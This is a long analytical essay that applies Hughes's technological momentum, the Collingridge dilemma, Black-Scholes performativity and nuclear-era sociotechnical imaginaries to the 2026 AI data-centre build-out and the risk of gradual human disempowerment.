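Samuel Insull took charge of a small Chicago electricity company in 1892, bought out its competitors and cut prices to reach as many customers as possible. He understood that most of the cost of electricity lay in the equipment, which cost the same whether it ran or stood idle. Engineers call the ratio of average to peak output the load factor. If the average output of a 100-megawatt station rises from 30 megawatts to 60, the fixed cost of each unit of electricity halves. So Insull looked for customers who needed power at different times of day, such as factories, trams and households.

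Berlin's main utility worked under a contract with the city, which took a share of the income and bought the company in 1915. The utility concentrated on industry and transport and gave less attention to poorer households. In London, local authorities protected their control over their own districts, and Parliament let them buy out private companies. According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, nervous small-town councils elsewhere in Victorian England delayed electrification for years. Around the First World War, Greater London had about 70 power stations and ten different frequencies, so a motor that ran in one district might not run in the next.

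The contrast didn't last. In 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid, and engineers converted the districts that used the wrong frequency. London ended up with a large interconnected system like the others, which a determinist could fairly cite as evidence. But politics had affected who got electricity first, what they paid and who owned the supply. The fragmented system also had momentum, because the many companies and councils that ran it defended it until Parliament overruled them.

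### From fertiliser to petrol

Hughes had introduced the idea of momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia for fertiliser by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. The war created a huge demand for explosives, which also needed ammonia, so BASF built a second works at Leuna. After the war, it had expensive plant and a large staff skilled in high-pressure chemistry, and it looked for something else to do with them.

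BASF began making methanol in 1923, then turned to making petrol by forcing hydrogen into coal, a process called hydrogenation. IG Farben, which BASF had by then merged into, started production at Leuna in 1927. Soon afterwards the price of oil collapsed, and petrol made from coal cost far more than imported petrol. IG Farben had invested too much in the process to give it up easily. In December 1933 it reached an agreement with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed sales of the fuel at a profitable price. Coal hydrogenation later kept Germany fighting in the Second World War, according to Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*.

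Hughes thought momentum helped explain why the company came to terms with the Nazis. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, gives more weight to a national motive. Germany had plenty of coal, and its scientists and engineers wanted to make sure it would never run short of liquid fuel. The two explanations are compatible, but the second means the case can't show how far momentum would have carried the process without a government that wanted the petrol.

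The case is still valuable because competition worked against the programme. Imported oil was cheaper, and an ordinary market would probably have ended the work. IG Farben kept going because it already had the plant and the people, and then found a customer willing to pay the higher price.

### Between determinism and SCOT

In a later essay, Hughes placed momentum between technological determinism and social constructivism. According to a review of the collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, he found that each theory captured only part of what happens. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it shapes them more and becomes harder to change, although they never lose all influence over it. Both theories could therefore be right about the same technology at different stages.

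For Hughes, a system includes companies, laws and trained people as well as machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) concluded that anyone who wants to manage technological change has to master its politics and economics too. In *Momentum*, Feenberg accepts the middle position that technology depends on human choices but people aren't free to make whatever they please.

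One weakness of the metaphor is that historians can't calculate momentum as physicists can. Hughes offers no way to tell in advance when a system has matured. If historians infer a technology's momentum from its survival, then using momentum to explain that survival is circular, like the claim that any technology people gave up can't have been decisive. To avoid this, they need to measure the commitments separately, for example by the money companies have spent, the length of their contracts and the number of people whose skills are useful only in that system.

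### The Collingridge dilemma

Momentum makes it hard to regulate a technology before it does harm. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*). By the time its effects are known, the technology is hard to change.

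One of his cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s so that petrol would burn smoothly in more powerful engines. Car manufacturers then designed engines that needed the additive, and refineries organised production around it. By the time governments wanted to remove the lead, the fuel and the engines depended on each other, so both had to change. The United States began its phase-out in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

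Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions they could reverse. In his view, a good choice leaves other options open, and its errors come to light quickly, do limited damage and cost little to correct. Very large projects and those that take many years to build do badly on these tests, because the builders spend most of the money before they can learn whether the project was a good idea.

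The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the dilemma assumes knowledge normally grows over time while control shrinks. But neither depends only on time, which makes leaded petrol an awkward case for the dilemma. Public health experts warned against it in the 1920s, after workers who made the lead additive had died. They had the knowledge early but lacked the power to act on it. The industry also paid for much of the later research on whether leaded petrol was safe, so its power affected what other people knew.

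The objection also gives reason for hope, because a government can learn sooner by paying for independent trials and keep control for longer by granting permits that expire. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews Collingridge's work with attention to accountability, which the simple version of the dilemma leaves out. Accountability matters because a company that doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes has little reason to keep its decisions reversible.

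### The build-out in 2026

The AI build-out is quickly acquiring the commitments that give a system momentum. The largest cloud companies have spent more than $1 trillion on data infrastructure since 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at another $745 billion.

Single sites now use as much power as a city. Oracle told investors in September that it had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings on a campus in Abilene, Texas. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a conversion by the research group Epoch AI that puts those six at 618 megawatts. Meta has signed an agreement with a Louisiana utility for 7 gigawatts, about eleven times as much, to supply a site called Hyperion. That is the power Meta plans to use, not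 what the site draws today.

Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. But the bank expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, and about half of that planned for 2028, to open on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes such delays to limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Chip supply is another limit, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

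A shortage of electrical transformers slows the building of AI data centres, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what AI is for. In Collingridge's terms, the delay helps if people use it to find out what the technology does, though they may not.

### Local bans and the Texas pause

Opposition to data centres has spread quickly in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, it blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). In the second quarter, the total fell to $68 billion, from 45 projects. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count by the firm Relae, which includes only cancellations and found 16, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped eleven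 of the 16 by refusing permission or banning data centres, and developers withdrew the other five.

These sums aren't comparable with the $745 billion, because companies spread a project's cost over several years and many delayed projects still go ahead.

Texas offers a better test of what a pause can do. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to stop approving connections for new data centres until it had audited them. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that developers had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. That is more than five times the most the grid has ever supplied, and nobody expected most of it to be built. HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT limited the audit to between 250 and 300 projects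 and had already planned most of the checks. The order didn't cover data centres that were already approved and under construction, outside ERCOT's area, or generating all their own power.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, and this order affected even sites with their own power. On 3 November he lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Two weeks later the regulator resumed its reviews, although ERCOT wasn't due to report until 10 December (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. ERCOT's hold on grid connections stayed in place, and Hinojosa has promised a new pause on permits when she takes office in January.

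The pauses may have little effect on construction. According to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity. If Texas extended it for another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Builders have already started on about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, and only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval. Slow construction causes far more delay than the pauses do.

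ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) forecasts a sharp slowdown from 2027 and classes the 276 gigawatts still in planning as at risk. This forecast is closer to Rystad's than it sounds, because ABI also expects the 70 gigawatts under construction to go ahead, and Rystad had already discounted most of the speculative projects that ABI counts.

Hill County in Texas passed a one-year ban on data centres in its rural areas, but withdrew it after a developer sued. A ban that survives only moves the building, and ABI expects projects to shift to remote sites with their own power and to countries such as Canada. A county without a data centre can still lose jobs to AI that runs somewhere else. Most protesters object to electricity bills, water use and pollution, and they could win on all of these without changing how much work and judgement people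 hand to AI.

### What would be hard to undo

A company that borrows to build a data centre has to repay the loan however it uses the computers. Power contracts add to its obligations. From January 2027, new contracts in Virginia will require data centres to pay for grid capacity for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Rystad expects rules like these to matter more than the pauses, because they discourage speculators. They also protect households from paying for power lines that nobody uses.

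But they add to momentum, because a company that must pay for 14 years of grid capacity has good reason to keep using it. A 2025 Texas law comes closer to Collingridge's advice in one respect. It makes large new users accept that the grid operator can cut them off in an emergency, so at least the decision to supply them stays easy to reverse.

Chips are expensive, but they are less of a long-term commitment than power lines and gas turbines, which last much longer. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years, so they have to keep buying new ones to maintain the same computing capacity. A government that wanted less AI computing in the 2030s could restrict replacements without demolishing anything.

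The commitments that matter most for disempowerment are probably made by the organisations that use AI. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draw up its staff rotas. In the first year, the hospital can easily give the job back to the people who used to do it. Once they have left and the payroll and admissions software depends on the AI's output, going back means hiring and training staff and changing the other systems. Lead became hard to remove from petrol in the same way, once engines and refineries had been adapted to it. Counting data centres doesn't measure this dependence, and pausing their construction wouldn't prevent it.

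How the computers are used is much more open. The same chips can run a system that helps a doctor check a diagnosis or one that makes the diagnosis alone. But Hughes's history suggests that fixed costs will influence which systems are sold. Like Insull's generators, AI chips cost nearly as much idle as busy, so their owners want customers at every hour. If demand for AI that assists people falls short, the owners will have a strong reason to sell AI that replaces people, or to look for a government that will buy what private customers won't, as IG Farben did.

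Spare capacity can also serve the public. Hughes gave the example of a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to power the production of explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years over what to do with it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that brought cheap electricity to a poor region. Because the dam already existed, people were bound to look for a use for it, but its existence didn't determine which use they chose.

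### Is there still time to steer?

Going by Rystad's figures, people have largely missed the chance to decide how much computing the United States will have in 2028. They can still influence where later data centres go and who pays for them, as the Texas election showed. They have more freedom to decide what AI may do, since a 14-year power contract doesn't oblige anyone to automate a court or a welfare office.

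If organisations could no longer manage without AI, that would be the clearest sign that this chance was closing. A regulator could test this by asking a hospital or a ministry to run an important service without AI for a week, much as banks rehearse computer failures. Other signs would be that customers can't change suppliers without rebuilding their systems, and that organisations no longer employ people able to overrule the AI. If organisations lose these people, control will become harder even if nobody builds another data centre.

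Momentum therefore gives the irreversibility premise some support that doesn't depend on competition. Insull's company had few rivals left in Chicago when its system was hardest to change, and IG Farben persisted with a product that competition should have eliminated. If AI companies agreed to stop racing, the debts, the contracts and the loss of skills would remain.

But a system with momentum can still be changed, with difficulty. Parliament unified Britain's electricity supply, and governments eventually removed lead from petrol. Both changes were slow, and both depended on states that still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the leverage this need gives them. If undoing society's dependence on AI takes thirty years and the leverage lasts for twenty, people could fail even if they recognise the problem and start in time by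 any ordinary standard.

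## Option pricing and corporate AI adoption: pressure that beliefs create

A company that has promised to pay for 14 years of grid capacity has a reason to keep its data centre busy, and beliefs can create similar pressure. If managers expect investors and customers to punish companies without AI, they may adopt it for that reason alone. Once enough companies have done so, those without it do look backward. Sociologists call it performativity when a theory, forecast or model makes the world behave more as it describes. They have studied it most closely in share options trading, which left a record of prices.

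### Pricing an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and an option lets its holder buy it for $100 at any time in the next month. The value of that option is hard to work out. Before 1973, economists' formulas for it depended on quantities that nobody could measure well, such as how fast investors expected the share to rise.

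Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton found a way round this, which MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, traces through their papers and interviews. The argument starts with a hedge. If the option's price moves by about a third as much as the share's, an investor can buy three options, borrow one share and sell it, and small changes in the share price will cancel out. A position with almost no risk should earn no more than a safe loan, because otherwise traders would copy it until the prices adjusted. For the simplest kind of call option, that condition leads to this price:

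C = x·N(d₁) − c·e^(−rt)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(x/c) + (r + v²/2)t] / (v√t), and d₂ = d₁ − v√t.

Here x is the share's price, c the price at which the holder may buy it, t the time left in years and r the safe rate of interest. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The volatility, v, is how much the share's price typically fluctuates over a year. The share's expected growth no longer appears in the formula, so traders can look up every input except the volatility. At a volatility of 30%, and ignoring interest, the option on the $100 share is worth about $3.45.

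Traders can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify an option's market price. If the formula is right, this implied volatility should be the same for all options on the same share with the same expiry date. Economists tested the formula mainly by checking whether it was.

The derivation assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the safe rate, and that nobody pays a penalty for selling borrowed shares. All three assumptions were far from true in 1973.

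### How prices moved towards the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, the year Black and Scholes published their option-pricing formula. They had already tested the formula against prices in the older, informal New York market and found only a rough fit. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that the first Chicago prices fitted even worse. According to MacKenzie, the discrepancies had become too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s.

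MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argue that the formula succeeded because the market changed to resemble it, not because it described a pattern that was already there. The market changed partly because traders used the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices. From a sheet, a trader could see which of two options on the same share was expensive relative to the other, then sell that one and buy the cheaper one. These trades pushed the two prices towards the values on the sheet.

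The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. American rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, but the exchange's market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, gained an exemption. They could borrow the whole cost of a hedge if it stayed close to the one the theory prescribed. The theory also made options respectable. Many people had regarded them as gambling, but the exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that after Black-Scholes "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options".

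The close fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day and futures on the S&P 500 index lost 29%. If share prices moved as the formula assumes, the chance of such a fall in the futures would have been about one in 10¹⁶⁰. Since then, implied volatility has varied systematically between options on the same share or index, a pattern known as the volatility skew. The risk of another big fall does not fully explain the size of the skew. MacKenzie tentatively suggests that the skew works as the market's collective defence against a crash that could bankrupt its traders.

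### Stronger and weaker forms

*An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) distinguishes several levels of performativity, because people can use a theory without it changing anything. At the weakest level, generic performativity, people outside universities use some piece of economics. In effective performativity, their use of it affects economic life. In the strongest form, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the theory makes economic life more like what the theory describes.

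Using a theory can also make economic life less like the theory, an effect called counterperformativity. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford separate this from ordinary failure, which is common because markets hardly ever behave exactly as a model assumes. A model is counterperformative only if its own use produces the behaviour that contradicts it. Portfolio insurance, a strategy based on option theory, may have had this effect in the 1987 crash. Investors who used it sold index futures as prices fell, and so many sold at once that they probably drove prices down further, although the theory assumed that nobody's trades affected prices. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains.

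MacKenzie prefers these terms to "self-fulfilling prophecy" for two reasons that matter for AI. First, a prophecy works through belief, whereas a model can also work through software, rules and routines that people follow without believing in the model or even knowing about it. Second, he thinks the phrase wrongly suggests that any claim would come true if important people repeated it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, their formula wouldn't have lasted, because people who bought options at those prices would have steadily lost money and others would have got rich by exploiting the error.

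Edward Thorp's trading supports this. In 1967 Thorp, a mathematician, was using a nearly identical formula to find overpriced options to sell. He profited from the formula before the market had adopted it, so it must have captured something real about what options were worth.

### How much did the formula do?

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, tested the performative account against a market that predated the Black-Scholes model. In the 1870s New York brokers sold one-month options for a fixed $1 a share plus commission, and negotiated the price at which the buyer could exercise them. Mixon took weekly quotations for about a dozen shares from a financial newspaper, covering January 1873 to June 1875, and calculated the implied volatilities. Their patterns, including the skew, resembled those of the early 2000s.

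Options had become cheaper. For a share with a volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that implied volatility fell from 54% in the 1870s to 36% on a modern exchange. In the example of the $100 share, an option worth $3.45 would have cost buyers about $6.20 in the 1870s and about $4.15 today. Much of the fall came as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes most of it to the exchange and less to the model.

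Years of trading with Black's sheets can't have caused an improvement on opening day. But the exchange explains the later narrowing less well, because prices were still some way from the formula after it opened. The skew might even support MacKenzie's argument, if it existed before traders had the formula, faded while they relied on it and returned after 1987. That account is probably too simple, since Mixon cites research by Mark Rubinstein that found skews in modern options before the crash as well, and their direction changed over time.

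Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, rejects the claim more completely, arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the 1987 crash proves it. But MacKenzie's definition requires only that prices moved closer to the theory, and a crash in 1987 can't show that they hadn't done so by 1978. No one claimed that the match was perfect. Black (1976), in *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, told subscribers that an option's calculated value rarely equalled its market price. The two couldn't always have been equal, because buyers paid $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 for the same option while Polaroid's shares stood at $37.50.

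More importantly, though, Brisset is right that traders who used the formula couldn't make share prices move as gently as it assumed. They could bring option prices closer to the formula because they set those prices themselves. Likewise, widespread belief in AI can make companies buy it, but can't make it good at the work.

### Mandates and investors

Some companies now require their employees to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that teams would have to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people, and that AI use would count in performance reviews. A manager who doubts that AI can do the work still has to follow the rule, much as a Chicago trader could use Black's sheets without trusting the theory. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to hire, so it can reduce hiring before anyone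 has measured what AI can do. The memo shows how a belief about AI can turn into pressure on people who don't share it, though one company's memo doesn't show how common such rules are.

Investors can put similar pressure on chief executives. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, so if they expect AI to cut costs, a chief executive can please them by announcing job cuts and crediting AI before it has saved any money. This also makes announcements of AI layoffs poor evidence of what AI can do. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers has a reason to attribute its layoffs to AI, because that explanation is more flattering.

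A mistaken belief about AI could last much longer than a mistaken option price. A trader who used a bad formula would start losing money within days, and others would profit by correcting the mistake. A company that replaces its customer-service staff with AI may not learn for years whether it was wise, because it can't see how it would have done had it kept them, and no arbitrageur can make easy money from its error.

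### Adoption and advantage

Mandates and investors can push companies to adopt AI even where it doesn't yet pay, so the number of companies using it is a poor measure of its advantage. Profits aren't a reliable measure either. Companies often pay for a new technology long before they benefit from it. And even if AI cut costs for every company that adopted it, competition might force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. Their profits would then stay the same, but a company that had refused AI would be in serious trouble.

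Software offers a more direct measure, because researchers can count both what programmers do and what they finish. The two can differ widely, since people also have to decide what to build, test the code and put it together before a release. A manager who tracks only the amount of code could therefore overestimate what AI has added, and other companies might set their targets based on that manager's account.

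Only a minority of American companies report using AI in the Census Bureau's surveys. Many of the others are small local businesses whose rivals don't use it either. If refusing AI carries a large penalty, most companies have not yet faced it.

### Two outcomes from one technology

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the source of the pressure matters. Suppose a company's gain from adopting AI, compared with holding out, is a + b·s, where a is AI's own advantage, s is the share of rivals that have adopted it, and b is the strength of the pressure their adoption creates.

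First suppose that AI isn't yet profitable and each adopter loses 1 unit a year, so a = −1. Investors and customers regard a company that hasn't adopted AI as backward, so it loses 3 units times the share of its rivals that have adopted (b = 3). Then suppose instead that each adopter gains 1 unit a year, so a = 1, and the pressure from investors and customers stays the same.

| Share of rivals adopting | Gain if a = −1 | Gain if a = +1 |
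|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| 1 | +2 | +4 |

When a = −1, there are two stable outcomes. If nobody has adopted AI, a company that tries it loses 1, so nobody starts. If everyone has adopted it, a company that gives it up alone loses 3 instead of 1, so nobody stops. The tipping point is one third of companies, above which adoption spreads to everyone and below which it dies out. Companies are worse off when all of them adopt than when none do.

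Whether companies adopt depends on how many rivals they expect to adopt, even when the technology is the same. If every company expects half its rivals to adopt, each expects to gain 0.5 by adopting, so they all adopt and the forecast proves too low. If every company expects only a fifth to adopt, each expects to lose 0.4 and stays out. A consultant can therefore bring about adoption by persuading enough companies that it is inevitable.

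When a = +1, the forecast can affect how quickly companies adopt AI, but not how many eventually do. Each company gains by adopting even if no other company does, so full adoption is the only stable outcome.

Real pressure is harder to divide up. Some of b may come from opinion, but some may come from rivals that use AI to cut prices, and a change of opinion wouldn't remove that part. The value of a also differs between companies and rises as AI improves, so a company that adopts AI because of fashion in 2026 might find by 2029 that it would have needed it anyway.

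### Leaving together

A chief executive may reasonably reply that none of this helps her, because pressure that comes from other people's beliefs still costs her company money. If investors sell the shares of companies without AI, she may lose her job whether or not they are right. For a company deciding alone, the competition premise holds equally in both versions of the example.

When a = −1, companies can escape the pressure to adopt AI if enough of them give it up together. If 60% give it up, the other 40% still gain by keeping it, and the companies that left soon come back. If 70% give it up, the rest have a reason to follow, and afterwards the agreement needs no enforcement because no company wants to break it. When a = +1, each company would gain by cheating however many agree to hold back, so someone has to keep enforcing the agreement.

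During the 1987 crash, people escaped a trap that beliefs had created. On the evening of 19 October, banks were refusing to lend to share-dealing firms because they feared the firms would fail, and without loans the firms might well have failed. At Chicago's Mercantile Exchange, buyers of index futures owed sellers about twenty times the usual daily sum. According to MacKenzie, Federal Reserve officials telephoned leading bankers and pressed them to keep lending, and most did. The next morning the exchange was still $400 million short. Three minutes before trading was due to start, its bank agreed to cover the gap.

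The rescue worked because a few banks mattered most and one authority could reach all of them overnight. It also helped that a central bank can lend in a crisis. Nobody has that kind of influence over thousands of companies and their shareholders. But a government could weaken the pressure without organising a collective exit, for example by requiring listed companies to disclose how much of their claimed AI savings they have measured. If investors learned that the savings were small, they would have less reason to punish companies that waited to adopt AI.

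Comparing listed companies with similar private ones would help show how much of the pressure to adopt AI comes from investors. If listed companies adopted AI much faster but gained no more from it, investors would be the likely cause. If both groups adopted it at the same rate, and adopters outperformed companies that didn't adopt it, AI's own advantage would be the better explanation. Among states, an armed rival may impose a penalty that doesn't depend on investors' opinions.

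### Expecting workers to become obsolete

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment, which is performative, although they don't use that word. If people expect AI to overtake human workers, they have less reason to invest in human skills, even while those skills are still valuable. Young people may decide against long training, for example, and employers may stop offering it.

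Suppose an accounting firm expects AI to do most of its work by 2032 and stops hiring trainees in 2026. By 2032 it has few accountants with five years' experience. This shortage makes AI look better by comparison, even if AI has improved less than the firm expected. In the terms of the example, the firm's forecast has raised a. The pressure to adopt AI began as a belief but now reflects a real advantage, which the firm can't reverse by changing its mind because training new accountants would take years.

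This supports the disempowerment argument, but it also means that part of the outcome depends on what people believe now. The mechanism can work in reverse too. If too many students avoid a profession and AI then falls short of expectations, practitioners become scarce, and higher pay should attract new entrants. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would have run short of radiologists long before AI could replace them. High salaries would eventually have brought students back, but patients would have had to wait for them to qualify.

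## Nuclear power in two countries and the AI race: how nations picture the future

Hinton's forecast about radiologists could only have come true through the choices of hospitals and students. Governments can do more with a picture of the future, because they can write it into laws, budgets and even constitutions. *Containing the Atom* (2009), by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, compares how the United States and South Korea pictured a future with nuclear power. American officials pictured a state that could keep a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean officials pictured a technology that would make a poor country strong.

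### Containment and development

The two programmes had a common source. President Eisenhower offered the world peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and three years later South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul. The American company Westinghouse supplied South Korea's first power reactor, which began commercial operation in 1978.

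In the United States, the government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might otherwise escape control. It promised to contain the radiation, the waste and the financial damage from an accident. Opponents challenged these promises in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that regulators could let an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restart without considering the psychological harm to its neighbours. In another ruling that year, it let regulators assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation when they licensed power stations. Both rulings left regulators to judge whether the danger was under control.

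South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung Hee, treated science as a means of national development. His 1972 constitution, issued to extend his rule, directed the state to promote science and technology for the sake of the economy. In 1975 the law capped a nuclear operator's liability at 3 billion won, or $6.2 million. Jasanoff and Kim contrast the Korean limits with an American total of $10 billion, which dates from much later. But even in 2001, South Korea raised its cap to only 50 billion won, or about $40 million. A state-owned company ran the reactors, and the government would probably have had to pay for a disaster anyway, so the gap doesn't prove that Koreans worried less about accidents.

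The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led South Korean newspapers to ask whether the country's own plants were safe, but the government kept building. When the safety of two planned reactors became a political issue in 1988, the science ministry invited foreign experts to review them and reassure the public. American utilities, by contrast, ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the accident, although orders had already been falling.

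Even South Korean opponents of nuclear power sometimes accepted that it could serve the nation. In the 1990s an international consortium planned to supply North Korea with reactors of a South Korean design. Many activists in the South who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with its opponents, welcomed the plan because they hoped it would ease tension and relieve hardship in the North.

Local people could block a nuclear waste site without changing the programme that produced the waste. Between 2003 and 2005, residents of the rural town of Buan were divided over a planned repository, and many fought it. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* finds that residents' ideas of a good future continued to have little influence on national policy. The government promised the region that accepted the waste $300 million, a yearly fee of $8.5 million and the headquarters of the company that runs the reactors.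 The offer was generous, but it gave residents no say in whether the country should build more reactors.

Jasanoff and Kim call such national pictures sociotechnical imaginaries. Jasanoff later defined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). Unlike a president's private hopes, Park's vision qualifies because agencies and laws kept it going after his death and officials went on presenting it to the public.

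### Did the picture make the difference?

The two countries differed in many other ways. South Korea had little fuel of its own, and until the late 1980s its governments could suppress protest. Valentine and Sovacool identify six conditions that supported nuclear expansion in Japan and South Korea. Two, campaigns linking technology to national revival and a technocratic ideology among policymakers, resemble an imaginary. The other four mostly concern political power, including central control of energy policy and the weakness of civic activism.

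In *To Go Nuclear or Not?*, Liu (2022) traces the divergence between South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear expansion from the mid-1980s onward to their security situations in the 1960s. Taiwan faced a nuclear-armed rival without an American guarantee, and put its money and scientists into developing a bomb. South Korea had American protection and invested in power stations. Its research institutes and state utility acquired foreign know-how, spin-off companies learned to make equipment and fuel, and universities opened departments to train staff.

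If Liu is right, "atoms for development" may partly have been a story officials told about a choice American protection had already narrowed. Rhee, at least, was also thinking about weapons. A physicist recalled that in 1957 the president asked him whether South Korea could build a bomb. Comparing two countries can't separate the effect of an imaginary from those of security, income and dictatorship. But it does show that much the same technology, and news of the same accident, didn't force governments into the same policy.

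### What co-production adds

SCOT explains a technology through the groups that care about it. Co-production adds that some of these groups may not exist until the technology does. South Korea had few nuclear engineers before it had a nuclear programme. The programme trained more, who then had a reason to want more reactors and the authority to tell the government it needed them.

American regulators similarly depended on a picture of the future. Their authority rested on people believing that reactors were dangerous enough to need regulators, but that experts could control them well enough for the plants to be acceptable. Each new safety rule reinforced both beliefs.

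This helps answer the complaint that SCOT takes groups and their preferences as given. But it also makes the explanation harder to test, because when a picture and an institution strengthen each other, it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. Liu's account has the same problem, since the engineers and companies that American protection made possible later became a reason to continue.

### AI as something inevitable

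Government plans for AI have more in common than the two nuclear programmes did. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise research by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they imagined different political, cultural and economic futures. Bareis and Katzenbach expect these visions to become hard to abandon, because investments need returns and politicians have to keep their promises.

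The nuclear comparison supports Jedlička's expectation that countries will take different approaches to AI. But the four strategies suggest that differences in how governments adopt AI may do little to preserve people's influence if those governments all believe they have no choice but to adopt it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's own study examines one text from each of three camps in the debate over AI's risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates technology and markets as the source of almost everything good. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalised people now. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text imagined, how it described society and the role of science, and how much control it attributed to people.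 They conclude that all three are determinist.

That conclusion stretches the word "determinist" too far. MIRI calls for an international "off switch", which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed, and DAIR defends people's right to refuse to build harmful systems. Both predict disaster if nobody acts, but a doctor who says a patient will die without surgery isn't a fatalist. By this standard, almost any serious warning would count as determinist, including the disempowerment paper, and the word would no longer distinguish that paper from the Mechanize essay.

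Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point about remedies. Each text presents its own solution as the only one that could work, whether global control, free markets or grassroots organising, which leaves little room for modest measures that governments could try and revise. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinist assumptions in national policies, but acknowledge that they haven't shown how these assumptions reach policymakers.

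Company leaders can act on their pictures of the future more directly. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) identified 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, then analysed 14 texts by seven of them, published between 2017 and early 2025. He labelled sentences by whether they expressed or rejected excessive faith in technology, and by how they dealt with people's concerns about AI.

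Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a much better, even utopian, world with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. This count includes writers who only called technology essential, without claiming that progress through it was inevitable. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then went on to manage, justify or play it down, often by proposing more technology. Andreessen's manifesto was the only text that acknowledged no risks.

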